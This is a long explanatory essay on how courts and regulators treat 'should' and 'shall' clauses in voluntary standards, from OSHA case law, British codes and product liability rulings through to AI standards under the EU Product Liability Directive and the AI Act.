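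OSHA's standards contained nearly 200 advisory clauses, and its *Revocation of Advisory and Repetitive Standards* (1984) later explained how they got in. OSHA had copied some clauses word for word, including one saying that agitators for spray finishing "should" preferably run on compressed air, water or low-pressure steam. In a few others it had changed "should" to "shall". It had also ordered employers to comply with whole industry documents, which also contained "should" clauses.

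OSHA treated all of these clauses as binding. It argued that a standard could not be merely advisory, because the Act defines a safety standard as one that "requires" certain conditions or practices and orders every employer to comply with OSHA's standards. Employers replied that section 6(a) let OSHA adopt consensus standards only as written, and that ANSI had written these clauses as advice.

### Changing "should" to "shall"

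The Tenth Circuit's *Usery v. Kennecott Copper Corp* (1977) arose from an accident at a smelter in Magna, Utah. In November 1974, a worker hooked a six-foot plank onto a bracket as a scaffold to reach a leak 10 to 11 feet above the ground. He fell while either working on the scaffold or climbing up to it. It had no guardrails, and OSHA cited Kennecott under a rule that guardrails and toeboards "shall" be installed on platforms more than ten feet high. The rule was based on an ANSI clause with the same wording, except that the clause said "should".

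An administrative law judge fined Kennecott $350. The company appealed to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *The OSH Act* explains that the Commission is independent of OSHA and hears challenges to its citations. A divided Commission threw out the citation, and OSHA took the case to the federal appeals court. OSHA argued that changing the verb was a formality because employers had to comply with every standard, whatever its wording.

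The Tenth Circuit sided with Kennecott. Congress had relaxed the usual safeguards only for standards that the people affected already agreed on, and ANSI's participants had agreed to recommend guardrails, not to require them. By changing "should" to "shall", OSHA had made a new rule without following the required procedure. The court treated the clause as invalid rather than turning it back into a recommendation, so OSHA could not enforce it.

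### Keeping "should" but reading it as "shall"

A year later another appeals court considered a clause in which OSHA had kept the word "should". Inspectors had cited two steel companies for cranes with unguarded moving parts or exposed electrical equipment. The rules on guarding used "shall", but a separate clause set out which cranes had to meet them. New cranes "shall" meet the design specifications, while cranes built before 31 August 1971 "should be modified" to meet them by February 1972, unless the crane could not feasibly be altered and already substantially complied. All the cited cranes were built before the 1971 date. If "should" had its normal meaning, the guarding rules were only advice for those cranes and all others of that age.

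OSHA had good evidence that it had intended the clause to be binding. The first version, from May 1971, said "shall be modified". Ten weeks later OSHA changed "shall" to "should", explaining that it wanted to give owners time and to reflect the ANSI text accurately. The clause also had a deadline and an exception, which would be unusual in advice.

Seitz (1978), in *Marshall v. Pittsburgh-Des Moines Steel Company*, accepted all of this for the court but still ruled against OSHA, because ANSI had not agreed on a mandatory rule. ANSI's code reserved "should" for advice. Eight other ANSI rules combined a verb with "unless" or "except". Seven of them used "shall", and the eighth, on signals, was in a section that was entirely advisory. Seitz concluded that the committee had chosen "should" deliberately. He saw "no difference" between changing the word, as in *Kennecott*, and reinterpreting it.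 OSHA could still make the clause mandatory, but only through the ordinary rulemaking procedure.

Seitz worked out what one "should" meant by checking how the committee had used its verbs in the rest of the document. If a committee drafting a standard now mixed "shall" and "should" carelessly, a court would have much weaker evidence of what the committee had agreed.

### "Shall comply" with a document full of "shoulds"

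OSHRC's *Brown & Root, Inc* (1980) dealt with incorporation by reference, in which a law makes an outside document part of itself by naming it. An OSHA rule for construction sites said that employers "shall comply" with a trade association's crane standard. That standard said that operators "should" observe established safety rules, and listed an ANSI code as one source of them. The ANSI code said that operators "should avoid carrying loads over people" and that cranes "should" have firm footing. OSHA alleged that one of Brown & Root's cranes had carried a load over people and that another, at the edge of an excavation, lacked firm footing.

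OSHA pointed out that every part of an industry standard is voluntary until a law adopts it. It argued, in effect, that if adoption can turn a voluntary "shall" into a legal duty, it can do the same for a "should". The Commission rejected the citation, relying on its precedents without answering this argument directly. One answer is that a legal order to comply with a standard removes only the employer's choice about whether to accept it. A "should" clause is advice even for those who have accepted the standard, so an employer can comply with all of it without taking the advice.

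### How an unenforceable clause blocked a general duty

OSHA could also use section 5(a)(1) of the Act, the general duty clause, which requires employers to protect their workers from "recognized hazards" that are likely to kill or seriously injure them. OSHA (1979) explained in a letter that its inspectors used the clause only where no specific standard applied. An employer who met a specific standard also met the general duty for the hazards that the standard covered.

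In *A. Prokosch & Sons Sheet Metal, Inc* (1980), the Review Commission (OSHRC) also ruled out citing an employer under the general duty by treating a "should" clause that could not be enforced as a standard as proof that the industry recognised the hazard.

In December 1975 inspector John Tomich visited a ten-storey residential building under construction in Middletown, New York. Over four days he watched a crane lift concrete, bricks and tools to the roof, over the two entrances that workers used. Neither entrance had a canopy. Tomich cited two subcontractors under the general duty clause, and two judges upheld the citations. One judge relied partly on a New York State code that required overhead protection in such places.

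On appeal, Prokosch argued for the first time that OSHA could not use the general duty because a specific standard covered the hazard. OSHA's construction rules incorporated the same ANSI crane code as in *Brown & Root*, including its advice to avoid carrying loads over people. OSHA asked to change the charge to a breach of that ANSI clause, but nobody could breach the clause because it said "should".

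The OSHRC majority accepted the whole argument. It reasoned that advisory standards still teach employers how to deal with hazards, and that an employer who follows one should be able to rely on having done its duty. This would be a good reason to protect an employer who had taken the advice, but it is a poor one for protecting employers on a site where a crane was carrying loads over doorways, which is close to what ANSI had advised against.

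Commissioner Cottine agreed that the clause was advisory but dissented on the general duty. He argued that an advisory clause requires nothing, so it does not meet the Act's definition of a standard, and only a standard can displace the general duty. He also quoted the Secretary's 1971 announcement that OSHA had not adopted ANSI's advisory provisions, which suggests that they could not excuse an employer from that duty. Cottine seems to have had the better argument, but the majority's ruling stood, so workers had less legal protection from a hazard covered by an official "should" clause than from one that no rule mentioned.

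### The 1984 clean-up

In May 1982, OSHA proposed to revoke 194 of its safety provisions, nearly all of them advisory. It said that it could not enforce them and that they stopped it from using the general duty clause. Its own advisory committee had asked it to wait until it could replace them with mandatory rules.

Of the 58 comments OSHA received, 22 generally supported the proposal and 18 generally opposed it. OSHA did not classify the other 18 either way. Twelve of the opponents wanted the agency to change the "shoulds" to "shalls" through proper rulemaking. Industry opponents included the Hoist Manufacturers Institute, which called the plan unwise, and the oil company Phillips Petroleum, which backed the advisory committee. The United Steelworkers argued that employers can at least learn from an unenforceable clause that a serious hazard exists.

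In February 1984 OSHA revoked 153 of the 194 provisions. They included three sections that repeated requirements found elsewhere, the sentence on older cranes from *Pittsburgh-Des Moines*, and the guardrail clause from *Kennecott*, in which OSHA had written "shall" without the power to do so. Many of the rest were minor, such as advice to hinge a cover so that workers could easily put it back. OSHA concluded that revoking the provisions would not harm workers' safety, but it gave no injury figures to support this.

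OSHA kept the other 41 advisory provisions. It listed 31 as valuable guidance and 14 as parts of mandatory provisions that made little sense without them. Four were on both lists. A footnote to the table of noise limits, for example, explained how to combine exposures of different lengths and gave a limit of 140 decibels for sudden noises. The Federal Communications Commission asked OSHA to keep its advisory standard on radio-frequency energy, saying that having no standard would leave a "vacuum".

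OSHA kept these provisions because it thought them too important to remove without a replacement, but it admitted that the enforcement problems would remain as long as the provisions stayed in place. It planned to eventually replace all 41 with mandatory rules.

OSHA also settled the question of incorporated documents for its general industry rules by amending section 1910.6 of its regulations. When one of these rules incorporates an outside standard, OSHA adopts only the provisions containing "shall" or other mandatory language. This limit remains in OSHA's *Incorporation by reference*, and the *Field Operations Manual* used by its inspectors repeats it. This fits Cottine's argument, since advice that OSHA has not adopted can hardly displace the general duty.

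The same regulation limits OSHA to enforcing particular editions of standards. To enforce a different edition, OSHA must publish a notice and make the text available. Its rule on overhead cranes, for example, still refers to ANSI's 1967 code. By contrast, undated references in ISO standards refer to the latest edition.

### When "should" did bind

The courts never ruled that "should" can't express a legal duty. A Kennecott company made much the same argument in FMSHRC's *MSHA v. Kennecott Minerals* (1985), decided under a separate mine safety law, and lost. Inspectors had cited it for a road without berms, the raised edges that stop trucks from driving off. The rule, as issued in 1970, began "Mandatory. Berms or guards should be provided". In 1974, "should" became "shall" in the official code without explanation or public notice.

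The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission criticised the silent correction but held that it made no difference. Another section of the same rules provided that any standard preceded by the word "Mandatory" was mandatory and that breaking one would lead to enforcement, so the label took precedence over the verb. The government had also proposed this rule publicly and taken comments on it, so nobody could complain that it had exceeded an agreement reached in a private committee.

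### Industry standards as evidence

OSHA can use an industry standard it has never adopted as evidence against an employer. To prove a breach of the general duty, OSHA has to show that the workplace had a hazard, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious physical harm, and that there was a feasible way to remove or reduce it. OSHA (2001) stated in a letter that consensus standards can be evidence that a hazard was recognised and that a feasible remedy existed.

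For example, OSHA has no specific rule on inspecting and maintaining warehouse racks. But according to *Industry standards enforcement*, a guide from the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, OSHA regularly cites an industry standard for steel storage racks to show employers how they could have corrected the hazard.

The verb matters much less for proving that the industry knew of a hazard. A committee that writes "operators should avoid carrying loads over people" shows that it knows loads can fall on people. An employer can still argue that the recommended measure was not feasible, or that the company dealt with the hazard in another way, but it can't so easily argue that nobody in the industry had thought of the danger.

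Companies that help write standards are especially exposed. Abrams (2016), in a paper for safety practitioners, warned that OSHA may treat a company as knowing about a standard because the company, or even its trade association, helped draft it. If regulators took the same approach to AI, a developer with engineers on a standards committee would find it hard to deny knowing about a risk the committee had described, even in a clause that used only "should".

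Recommendations have limits as evidence, though. An older OSHA disclaimer states that failing to follow its recommendations "is not, in itself, a violation" of the general duty. OSHA must prove every element in each case, and the duty does not cover lesser harms. OSHA also cannot fill these gaps with its own letters because, according to its *Letters of Interpretation*, they cannot create new obligations for employers.

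### British laws that give advice legal weight

In several British laws, Parliament has left a code as advice but specified what follows if someone ignores it.

The strongest version of indirect enforcement is in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. Section 16 lets the safety regulator, with a minister's consent, approve codes of practice that explain how employers can meet their broad duties under the Act. Under section 17, failing to follow an approved code is not an offence in itself. But if an employer is prosecuted for breaching a duty and did not follow a part of the code relevant to a point the prosecution must prove, the court must treat that point as proved unless the employer satisfies the court that it complied in some other way.

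Suppose a code advises employers to inspect a type of machine every month, and an employer inspects it twice a year. After an accident, the prosecutor proves that the code was relevant and that the employer did not follow it. The employer then has to show that its own approach was good enough, perhaps because sensors monitored the machine continuously. If it can't, it loses on that point. An employer can still use a better method than the code's, but an employer that ignored the code out of habit will struggle to find a defence. This resembles "comply or explain", except that the employer only has to explain if a case comes to court.

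The Highway Code, the official guide for road users in Great Britain, has a weaker effect. It uses "MUST" for rules that restate the law and words such as "should" for the rest. Under section 38(7) of the Road Traffic Act 1988, failing to follow the Code does not by itself make anyone liable to prosecution, but any party to civil or criminal proceedings can rely on the failure as tending to establish or disprove liability. If a driver follows the car in front too closely and hits it, a prosecutor can cite the Code's advice to leave at least a two-second gap on fast roads. The court weighs the lapse with the other evidence, and the driver does not have to prove anything because of it.

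British courts have also given weight to guidance where Parliament did not spell out its effect. The leading case, *R (Munjaz) v Mersey Care NHS Trust* (2005), concerned Ashworth, a high-security psychiatric hospital. A code issued under the Mental Health Act 1983 advised hospitals on how often doctors should review patients held in seclusion. Ashworth's policy set less frequent reviews once a patient had been in seclusion for a long time. Munjaz, who had been secluded there, argued that the policy was unlawful.

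The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the code was guidance rather than instructions, but that a hospital needed "cogent reasons" to depart from it. Lord Hope added that the hospital had to set out these reasons clearly, logically and convincingly. By three votes to two, the judges found that Ashworth had done enough. The code was written for mental hospitals in general and did not deal with the particular problems of high-security hospitals or very long seclusion.

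This test is stricter than a SHOULD in an internet standard because a judge reads the reasons and can reject them. But it applies to public bodies subject to guidance issued under a statute. This case would not require a private AI company to give a court cogent reasons for ignoring a recommendation in an ISO standard, but it might require a public hospital to do so if it departed from statutory guidance on using AI.

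### Why American agencies write "should" in their own guidance

A US agency that wants to give its advice more force has the same problem OSHA had, even if the agency wrote the advice itself. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires federal agencies to publish a proposed rule and take comments before imposing new binding obligations. Agencies can skip these steps for interpretive rules and statements of policy, which include most guidance. If a guidance document is binding in practice, a court may set it aside as a rule issued without the proper procedure.

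*Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000) concerned Environmental Protection Agency guidance that told state authorities how to review air pollution monitoring when they granted permits to power plants and factories. The document's last paragraph said that it was only guidance and created no enforceable rights. The federal appeals court in Washington wrote of the rest of the text, "It commands, it requires, it orders, it dictates," and set aside the whole document.

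The court also reasoned that guidance is binding for practical purposes if an agency treats it as controlling in the field, bases enforcement on it, or leads people to believe they must comply to get a permit. An agency therefore can't protect itself by changing every "must" to "should" and then punishing anyone who disagrees. But mandatory wording makes guidance much easier to challenge, so agencies have learned to avoid it. In 2007 the White House's budget office told them to keep words such as "shall" and "must" out of significant guidance, except in cases such as describing what a law already requires. The Food and Drug Administration has a similar regulation. Its guidance documents, including those on medical devices that use AI, explain that "should" means the agency recommends something but does not require it.

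The word "should" can understate how strongly an agency feels about a step. An ISO committee that writes "should" has normally decided that the clause ought to be a recommendation. An American agency may use the same word for a step that its staff think essential and expect to see in nearly every application, because it lacks the authority to require the step without making a rule. A company that treats the two uses alike may face a slow and difficult approval.

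### Applying this to AI standards

Suppose an AI standard contains the previous section's recommendation that an organisation should test each hiring model for sex bias every twelve months, and a company has never tested its model. What a regulator can do about it depends mostly on how the law uses the standard.

| How the law uses the recommendation | Position of the company that never tested |
|---|---|
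| The law orders companies to comply with the standard and does not mention its recommendations, as in *Brown & Root*. | Probably no breach, since the clause is still advice. |
| The regulator rewrites the clause as "shall", using its ordinary rulemaking powers. | Breach. |
| The law imposes a general duty to prevent the harm, and the standard serves as evidence. | The regulator has to prove a breach of the duty, but can use the clause to show that the industry knew of the risk and had a way to reduce it. |
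| The law treats the standard like a British approved code. | Once the prosecutor proves the failure to test, the company has to show that it met its legal duty in another way. |
| The law treats the standard like the Highway Code. | Either side can rely on the clause, and the court decides how much it matters. |
| The clause is in statutory guidance, and the employer is a public body. | Under the *Munjaz* test, the employer needs cogent reasons for not testing. |

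The exact outcome in *Kennecott* and *Pittsburgh-Des Moines* depended on section 6(a). OSHA's authority rested on an agreement among private parties, so it could not require more than they had agreed to. But a legislature that passes its own AI law can turn any recommendation into a duty, and so can a regulator with rulemaking powers if it follows the required procedure.

The courts' reasoning is still somewhat persuasive when a government adopts an AI standard because industry has accepted it. Companies often agree to a "should" that they would have opposed as a "shall". If regulators could later make such clauses mandatory without consulting anyone, companies would have good reason to resist recommendations in committee, and standards might contain less useful advice. Nobody tested this prediction in the OSHA cases, but it is a plausible consequence of what OSHA tried to do.

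The American general duty clause would not help much with a biased hiring model, because it covers only hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. An AI law with a wider duty, such as taking reasonable care to prevent discrimination, could use standards as evidence in the same way. But it could also recreate the *Prokosch* problem if it presumed that a company had met the wider duty whenever a specific standard covered the risk. A company could then ignore a recommendation and still cite it as evidence that a standard covered the risk. Legislators can prevent this with one sentence saying that only the requirements of an adopted standard can displace the wider duty.

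## How do courts use a standard's wording after someone is harmed?

Regulators usually act because a company has broken a rule, but a person hurt by a product can often sue for compensation without pointing to any broken rule. The court then has to decide how careful the company should have been, or how safe its product should have been. Lawyers on both sides look for documents that might help, and an industry standard is an obvious choice, even if no law has adopted it and the company never claimed to follow it.

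Most of the rulings below come from American courts and concern trucks, scaffolds and trailers, so they apply to AI by analogy. The EU's new law on defective products covers AI systems directly, but courts have not yet applied it.

### Negligence, defects and what a standard can prove

In a negligence claim, the injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Under strict product liability, the seller is liable if the product was defective and the defect caused the injury, even if the seller took every possible care. A product can be defective because of a manufacturing error, an unsafe design or inadequate warnings. To judge a design, many American courts ask whether its risks outweigh its benefits, or whether it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

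In Advocate Magazine's *The devil is in the details*, lawyers for claimants describe using a trade association's standard for portable generators as evidence of a design defect. Generators give off carbon monoxide, which can kill people indoors, and the standard required an automatic shut-off. That clause could serve at least four purposes in such a claim, and its verb matters more for some than for others.

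| What the clause helps to prove | How a claimant might use it | Does it matter whether the verb is "shall" or "should"? |
|---|---|---|
| The company did not take reasonable care. | Careful manufacturers fit a shut-off, and this one did not. | Somewhat. Skipping a requirement looks worse than declining advice, but neither settles the question. |
| The company knew of the hazard, or ought to have known. | The committee would not have written the clause if nobody knew that generators poison people. | Very little. |
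| A safer design was feasible. | Other manufacturers fit a shut-off at a price their customers accept. | Very little. |
| The company broke a legal duty. | A regulation orders manufacturers to comply with the standard. | A great deal. On the reasoning of the OSHA cases, a "should" remains advice even then. |

*An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveys reported American decisions and finds that compliance with a standard almost never settles a case, and that noncompliance rarely does so by itself. A standard's effect depended on what a party offered it to prove, whether it applied to that defendant and that risk, and whether it reflected what people knew at the time. Hurwitz and Lu describe their set of cases as relatively small and disclose that ChatGPT helped them research and draft the article, but their main finding agrees with a line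 of cases going back to the 1930s.

An exception applies when federal rules displace state law. Hurwitz and Lu cite *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a medical device case, for the point that standards formally adopted into regulation can define the limits of liability. A manufacturer subject to such standards may be able to defeat a claim that it should have done more than the federal rules required. A voluntary AI standard does not have this effect.

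### Why following the industry is not enough

The classic American case on industry practice is *The T. J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932). In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *T. J. Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale blew up off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. Neither tug had a working radio that could have picked up the weather warnings in time for it to shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. As Hand recounted on appeal, the trial judge held the tugs partly responsible for this reason.

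Hand upheld the finding although only some tugs carried radios at the time and it was not the general custom. In a passage that Hurwitz and Lu quote, he accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but held that an entire industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". He added that an industry "never may set its own tests" and that courts must in the end decide what care is required.

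A court therefore has more freedom than the certification auditor in the earlier example, who had to accept the hiring company's own limit of 0.50 for the impact ratio. A judge or jury deciding whether the company took reasonable care could find that limit far too low, even if every competitor used it.

Hand's reasoning also weakens a common defence for ignoring a "should", which is that hardly anyone in the industry follows the recommendation. If true, this is relevant, but the court can still conclude that the whole industry ought to have followed it.

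Courts treat safety laws differently from custom. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes influential summaries of American law called Restatements. Mundy (2023), in *Sullivan v. Werner Company*, quotes section 4 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which has two halves:

- If a product does not comply with an applicable safety statute or regulation, it is defective with respect to the risks that the rule was meant to reduce.
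- If it does comply, the court should take this into account, but the product may still be defective.

A safety law therefore sets a minimum. If a regulation required a shut-off on generators, the lack of one would make a generator defective in a poisoning case but not in an electric shock case. A generator with a shut-off could still be defective if, for example, the device reacted too slowly. Negligence law has a similar doctrine, negligence per se, under which breaking a safety statute can itself establish a lack of care.

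Section 4 of the Restatement covers statutes and regulations but not voluntary standards. A "shall" in a voluntary standard is only evidence until a regulation incorporates the standard, which can give the "shall" the stronger effect described in Section 4. State courts can also reject the Restatement, as Pennsylvania's has.

### "Not mandatory" as an argument

Product cases decided by whether an industry standard used "shall" or "should" are hard to find. Lawyers more often argue about whether the standard as a whole was mandatory. Those disputes are the closest evidence of how courts would treat the two words, because in both kinds of case one side argues that the manufacturer was free to do otherwise.

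In *Gillespie v. Edmier* (Cobbs, 2019), a truck driver in Illinois climbed into a dump trailer to level a load of mulch and fell from its steps on the way down. A cap for the trailer's tarpaulin covered the edge he might have gripped. The president of the company that owned the trailer thought a grab handle would have cost about $100. The driver's expert testified that the steps were badly spaced, were the wrong width and had no side rails, contrary to practices recommended by OSHA, ANSI and a trailer manufacturers' association.

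The trial judge gave judgment for the manufacturer without a trial, partly because OSHA's rules did not apply to trailers and industry standards were not mandatory. The appeals court reversed. Cobbs held that a jury could consider all of these standards in deciding whether the steps were unreasonably dangerous, and cited an earlier Illinois case that had allowed standards as evidence although they did not bind the defendant. The manufacturer also pointed out that cast iron steps had been usual in the industry since at least 1972. Cobbs gave this little weight, noting that the company had never tested whether the steps were safe. Her ruling allowed the driver's claim to go to a jury but did not decide whether the trailer was defective.

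According to Midpage's summary of the ruling, *Norris v. Excel Industries, Inc* followed a fatal accident on a Hustler Z mower that had no rollover protection. The manufacturer sold the protection as an option, and the mower met the relevant ANSI standard. This time it was the claimant who argued that the standard was "merely voluntary" and that other manufacturers fitted the protection to every mower. The court gave judgment for the manufacturer because the mower met the standard. It may also have helped the manufacturer that the danger was obvious, since the operator was experienced and had been hurt in a rollover within the previous year.

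*Norris* shows that some courts give a lot of weight to compliance with a voluntary standard, more than Hand's opinion might suggest. In each case, the side hurt by the standard argued that it was not mandatory.

The same would probably happen with a single clause that uses "should". Suppose a standard for medical chatbots requires a warning that the chatbot is not a doctor, and recommends that it direct users with chest pain to emergency services. A company includes the warning but ignores the recommendation, and a user with chest pain dies after the chatbot suggests an antacid. The company can truthfully tell the court that its product met every requirement. The claimant can reply that the experts who wrote the standard foresaw this danger and described a simple way to reduce it. Under the approach in *Gillespie*, a jury could hear both arguments. The company would have a stronger defence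 than if the clause had said "shall", but it might still lose.

KAN (2015), a German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, warned that a judge hearing a claim might decide that a company knew of the recommendations in an informative annex and had to follow them. KAN cited no case in which this had happened. It advised committees to decide whether they need a requirement and, if they don't, to consider leaving the clause out. Leaving it out would reduce the uncertainty for companies, but readers would lose the advice, and claimants would lose evidence that the industry knew of the danger.

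### Whether the jury hears about the standard at all

American juries decide many injury cases, but judges decide what evidence they may hear, so arguments about a standard are often resolved before trial. California and Pennsylvania have taken nearly opposite approaches to such evidence in strict liability claims about a product's design.

In the California case, William Kim lost control of his 2005 Toyota Tundra pickup on a wet mountain road in April 2010 and went over the edge, an accident that left him quadriplegic. He argued that the truck was defective because stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, was only optional. One of his experts estimated that adding it would have cost Toyota $300 to $350 per truck. The jury also heard that no other manufacturer offered it on 2005 pickups, even as an option, and found for Toyota.

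Writing for the California Supreme Court in *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp*, Kruger (2018) upheld the verdict. She held that a company may not use industry custom to argue that it acted reasonably and therefore owes nothing, because strict liability does not depend on reasonable conduct. But custom may be admissible as evidence about the design itself, since competitors' choices could reflect their own research on safety and cost. A judge can still exclude such evidence if it is more likely to mislead than to help, and must explain its limited purpose to the jury if the other side asks in time.

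The case was mainly about custom rather than written standards, but Kruger reasoned that the two are useful for much the same reason. Even Kim's lawyers accepted that technical standards could sometimes be evidence of an industry's research.

Justice Dato agreed with the result but thought the majority had been too generous to manufacturers. He thought that telling jurors what competitors did, without the reasons, was a little like telling them that a product had won the Good Housekeeping Seal of Approval without explaining the criteria. He also thought the evidence was worth more to claimants than to companies, because competitors' use of a safety feature clearly shows that it is feasible, while their failure to use it doesn't prove that a product without it is safe. His point seems right for standards too. If some companies meet a clause, that shows it can be met, but a certificate of conformity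 shows only that the product met the requirements the committee could agree on.

In Pennsylvania, Michael Sullivan fell through a six-foot mobile scaffold when its platform collapsed. He argued that users could accidentally rotate the pins that held the platform in place. The manufacturer, Werner, planned to have an expert testify that the design met OSHA and ANSI standards, but the trial judge excluded all evidence of compliance with those standards. During deliberations, the jurors asked whether OSHA inspects every product on the market, and the judge told them not to consider OSHA at all. When they asked to examine a scaffold, Werner's lawyers first had to cover its OSHA and ANSI stickers. The jury awarded Sullivan $2.5 million.

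In the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's lead opinion, Mundy agreed with the trial judge. She reasoned that compliance with a standard shows how the manufacturer behaved and what another organisation thinks of the product, and that neither is relevant to whether the product's risks outweigh its benefits. Presumably she would still let a manufacturer present the features that made the product comply, so Werner could have shown the jury how its pins worked but could not have added that ANSI would have approved of them.

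Only three of the six justices supported this opinion. In a concurrence published by the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, a fourth agreed with the result because of gaps in the trial record. The other two dissented. In *Pennsylvania Stays in a Minority of Two States*, the law firm Faegre Drinker counts only one other state that excludes such evidence and notes that the split leaves the rule uncertain.

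Sullivan had also sued for negligence but dropped that claim during the trial. This probably helped him, because Werner's compliance would have been relevant to whether it took reasonable care. In a state with Pennsylvania's rule, a claimant can therefore keep a standard that favours the manufacturer away from the jury by suing only over the product's design.

Mundy's reasoning would exclude many AI standards. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, for example, covers a company's management system and shows little about whether any particular model is safe. In a negligence case, the certificate would be some evidence of care, and a breach of one of the standard's "shall" clauses would be some evidence of carelessness.

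### AI injury suits so far

Families have sued chatbot makers after teenage users harmed themselves, and crash victims have sued Tesla over its driver-assistance systems. Hurwitz and Lu report that in the early AI cases some claimants argue that the lack of a safeguard was negligent, and the companies reply that no accepted standard yet requires one. This reply can't be a complete defence under *The T. J. Hooper*, but it may persuade a jury.

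The clearest use of a written standard is in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal case in Florida about a fatal crash. Tesla wanted to use SAE J3016, an engineering standard that sorts driving automation into levels, to show that its system was only "level 2" and needed the driver's full attention. The claimants asked the judge to exclude the standard as unfairly prejudicial. The judge allowed it, but in August 2025 the jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million.

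Tesla relied on J3016, but the jury still found against the company. The verdict doesn't show how much the jurors considered J3016. The part Tesla relied on classifies the kind of system a car has, and neither requires nor recommends any particular safeguard against drivers who stop paying attention.

No court appears to have decided an AI injury case on the basis of a "shall" or "should" clause in an AI standard, though it is hard to be certain because many suits settle or end without a published ruling. The absence of such a ruling would not be surprising, since the main AI standards are only a few years old and few laws have adopted them.

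Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to rely little on AI standards until more of the industry has adopted them. Their view is most convincing when a court is deciding what careful companies normally do, since a standard that few companies follow is poor evidence of normal practice. Such a standard can still be good evidence that companies knew of a hazard, and OSHA uses standards this way under the general duty clause.

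### The EU Product Liability Directive

Under European law, the status of a safety rule has a more precise effect. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.) Older products stay under the old rules, but a system can count as a new product if its provider substantially modifies it later.

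The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines "product" in Article 4 to include software. Its recitals state that this holds whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud, and that AI providers "should be treated" as manufacturers. The articles make that treatment binding by defining a manufacturer as anyone who develops a product. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

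The manufacturer is liable without proof of negligence, but only for death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Discrimination by itself is not covered, so a woman rejected by the biased hiring model in the earlier example would have to use another law.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including those listed in Article 7, such as foreseeable use, any ability to keep learning after release, and "relevant product safety requirements". A warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe, so a chatbot provider could not escape liability just by listing everything that might go wrong.

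The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is difficult when the evidence is inside a company's AI system. Article 10 therefore requires courts to presume a defect in certain situations. The most important one here is when a product breaches "mandatory product safety requirements" in EU or national law that are meant to protect against the risk of the damage suffered. The recitals give the example of a product that lacks a legally required means of logging its operation.

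The company can try to rebut the presumption. The Directive is less strict here than section 4 of the Restatement, under which a product that breaches such a rule is automatically defective with respect to the risk concerned.

### A legal duty, a "shall" and a "should" in the same case

Suppose a hospital uses AI software to decide which emergency patients doctors should see first. The software is much less accurate for women than for men. It gives a woman with a heart attack a low priority, and the delay leaves her with permanent heart damage. She sues the provider under the Directive.

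Her claim is strongest if the provider breached a legal duty. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy. Once that duty applies to the software, the court should presume that the software was defective if she proves that the provider breached the duty, because the duty protects patients from harm like hers. The court will also presume that the defect caused her injury if the injury is of a kind typically consistent with such a defect. But she still has to prove the breach, and there is a lot of room to dispute what level of accuracy is "appropriate". A breach of a purely administrative duty, such as registering the system late, would probably not help her, because it has little to do with the risk of a wrong ranking.

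Now suppose that a harmonised standard states that providers "shall" test accuracy separately for women and men and correct any large difference, and that the provider did neither. The standard is not a mandatory legal requirement, because a provider may meet the AI Act in some other way. Missing the "shall" therefore does not trigger the presumption of defect. But the provider can no longer rely on the standard to show that it met the Act's requirement on this point, and the woman's expert can use the clause to explain what an appropriate level of accuracy involves. If the provider cannot otherwise explain how it dealt with the difference, the court may well find that it breached the Act. That finding would trigger the presumption, but the woman would have had to take the extra step of establishing the breach.

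If the standard used "should" instead of "shall", the provider could skip the test and still conform. The woman could cite the recommendation only as one of the circumstances relevant to how much safety patients are entitled to expect, and a court might give it some weight or none.

The recommendation would be more useful against one particular defence. A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed while the product was under its control, unless a member state has removed this defence for that type of product. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the company itself knew. If a published standard recommended testing for differences between women and men, the provider could hardly prove that such a difference was impossible to discover. The argument would be the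 same if the standard said "shall" instead of "should".

A provider that met every "shall" in the standard would be in a better position but could still be liable. The Directive exempts a company if complying with legal requirements caused the defect. This defence is narrow, and complying with a voluntary standard probably doesn't qualify. Even where a law sets a minimum level of accuracy, a provider can usually exceed it, so the law would not be the cause of the defect.

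Finally, the standard might let the provider choose its own limit for the difference in accuracy. If the provider allowed a gap of 20 percentage points, measured a gap of 15, recorded the result and released the software, an auditor would find that it had complied with the clause. But the court has to decide what safety the public is entitled to expect, and the provider's own limit does not determine that.

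The record could also become the woman's best evidence. Under Article 9, a claimant who has made a plausible case can ask the court to order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the provider refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If it discloses the record, she learns that the provider knew about the 15-point gap and released the software anyway. If the clause had only recommended a test, the provider might never have run one, and she would have had to find the gap herself.

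## How do voluntary standards gain legal effect under the EU AI Act?

The hospital software provider in the last example was free to ignore the harmonised standard, but following one can give a provider a legal advantage. EU product law has worked this way since 1985. Legislators write only the "essential requirements", which state the results a product has to achieve, and standards bodies supply the technical detail. If a product meets a standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

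The AI Act uses this system for high-risk AI, which includes AI used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Nobody has yet tested an AI standard in an enforcement case, because the main high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027. The two leading court rulings on the status of harmonised standards concern crushed stone and toys, but they are a fairly good guide to AI because the legal mechanism is the same.

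### One clause, from request to citation

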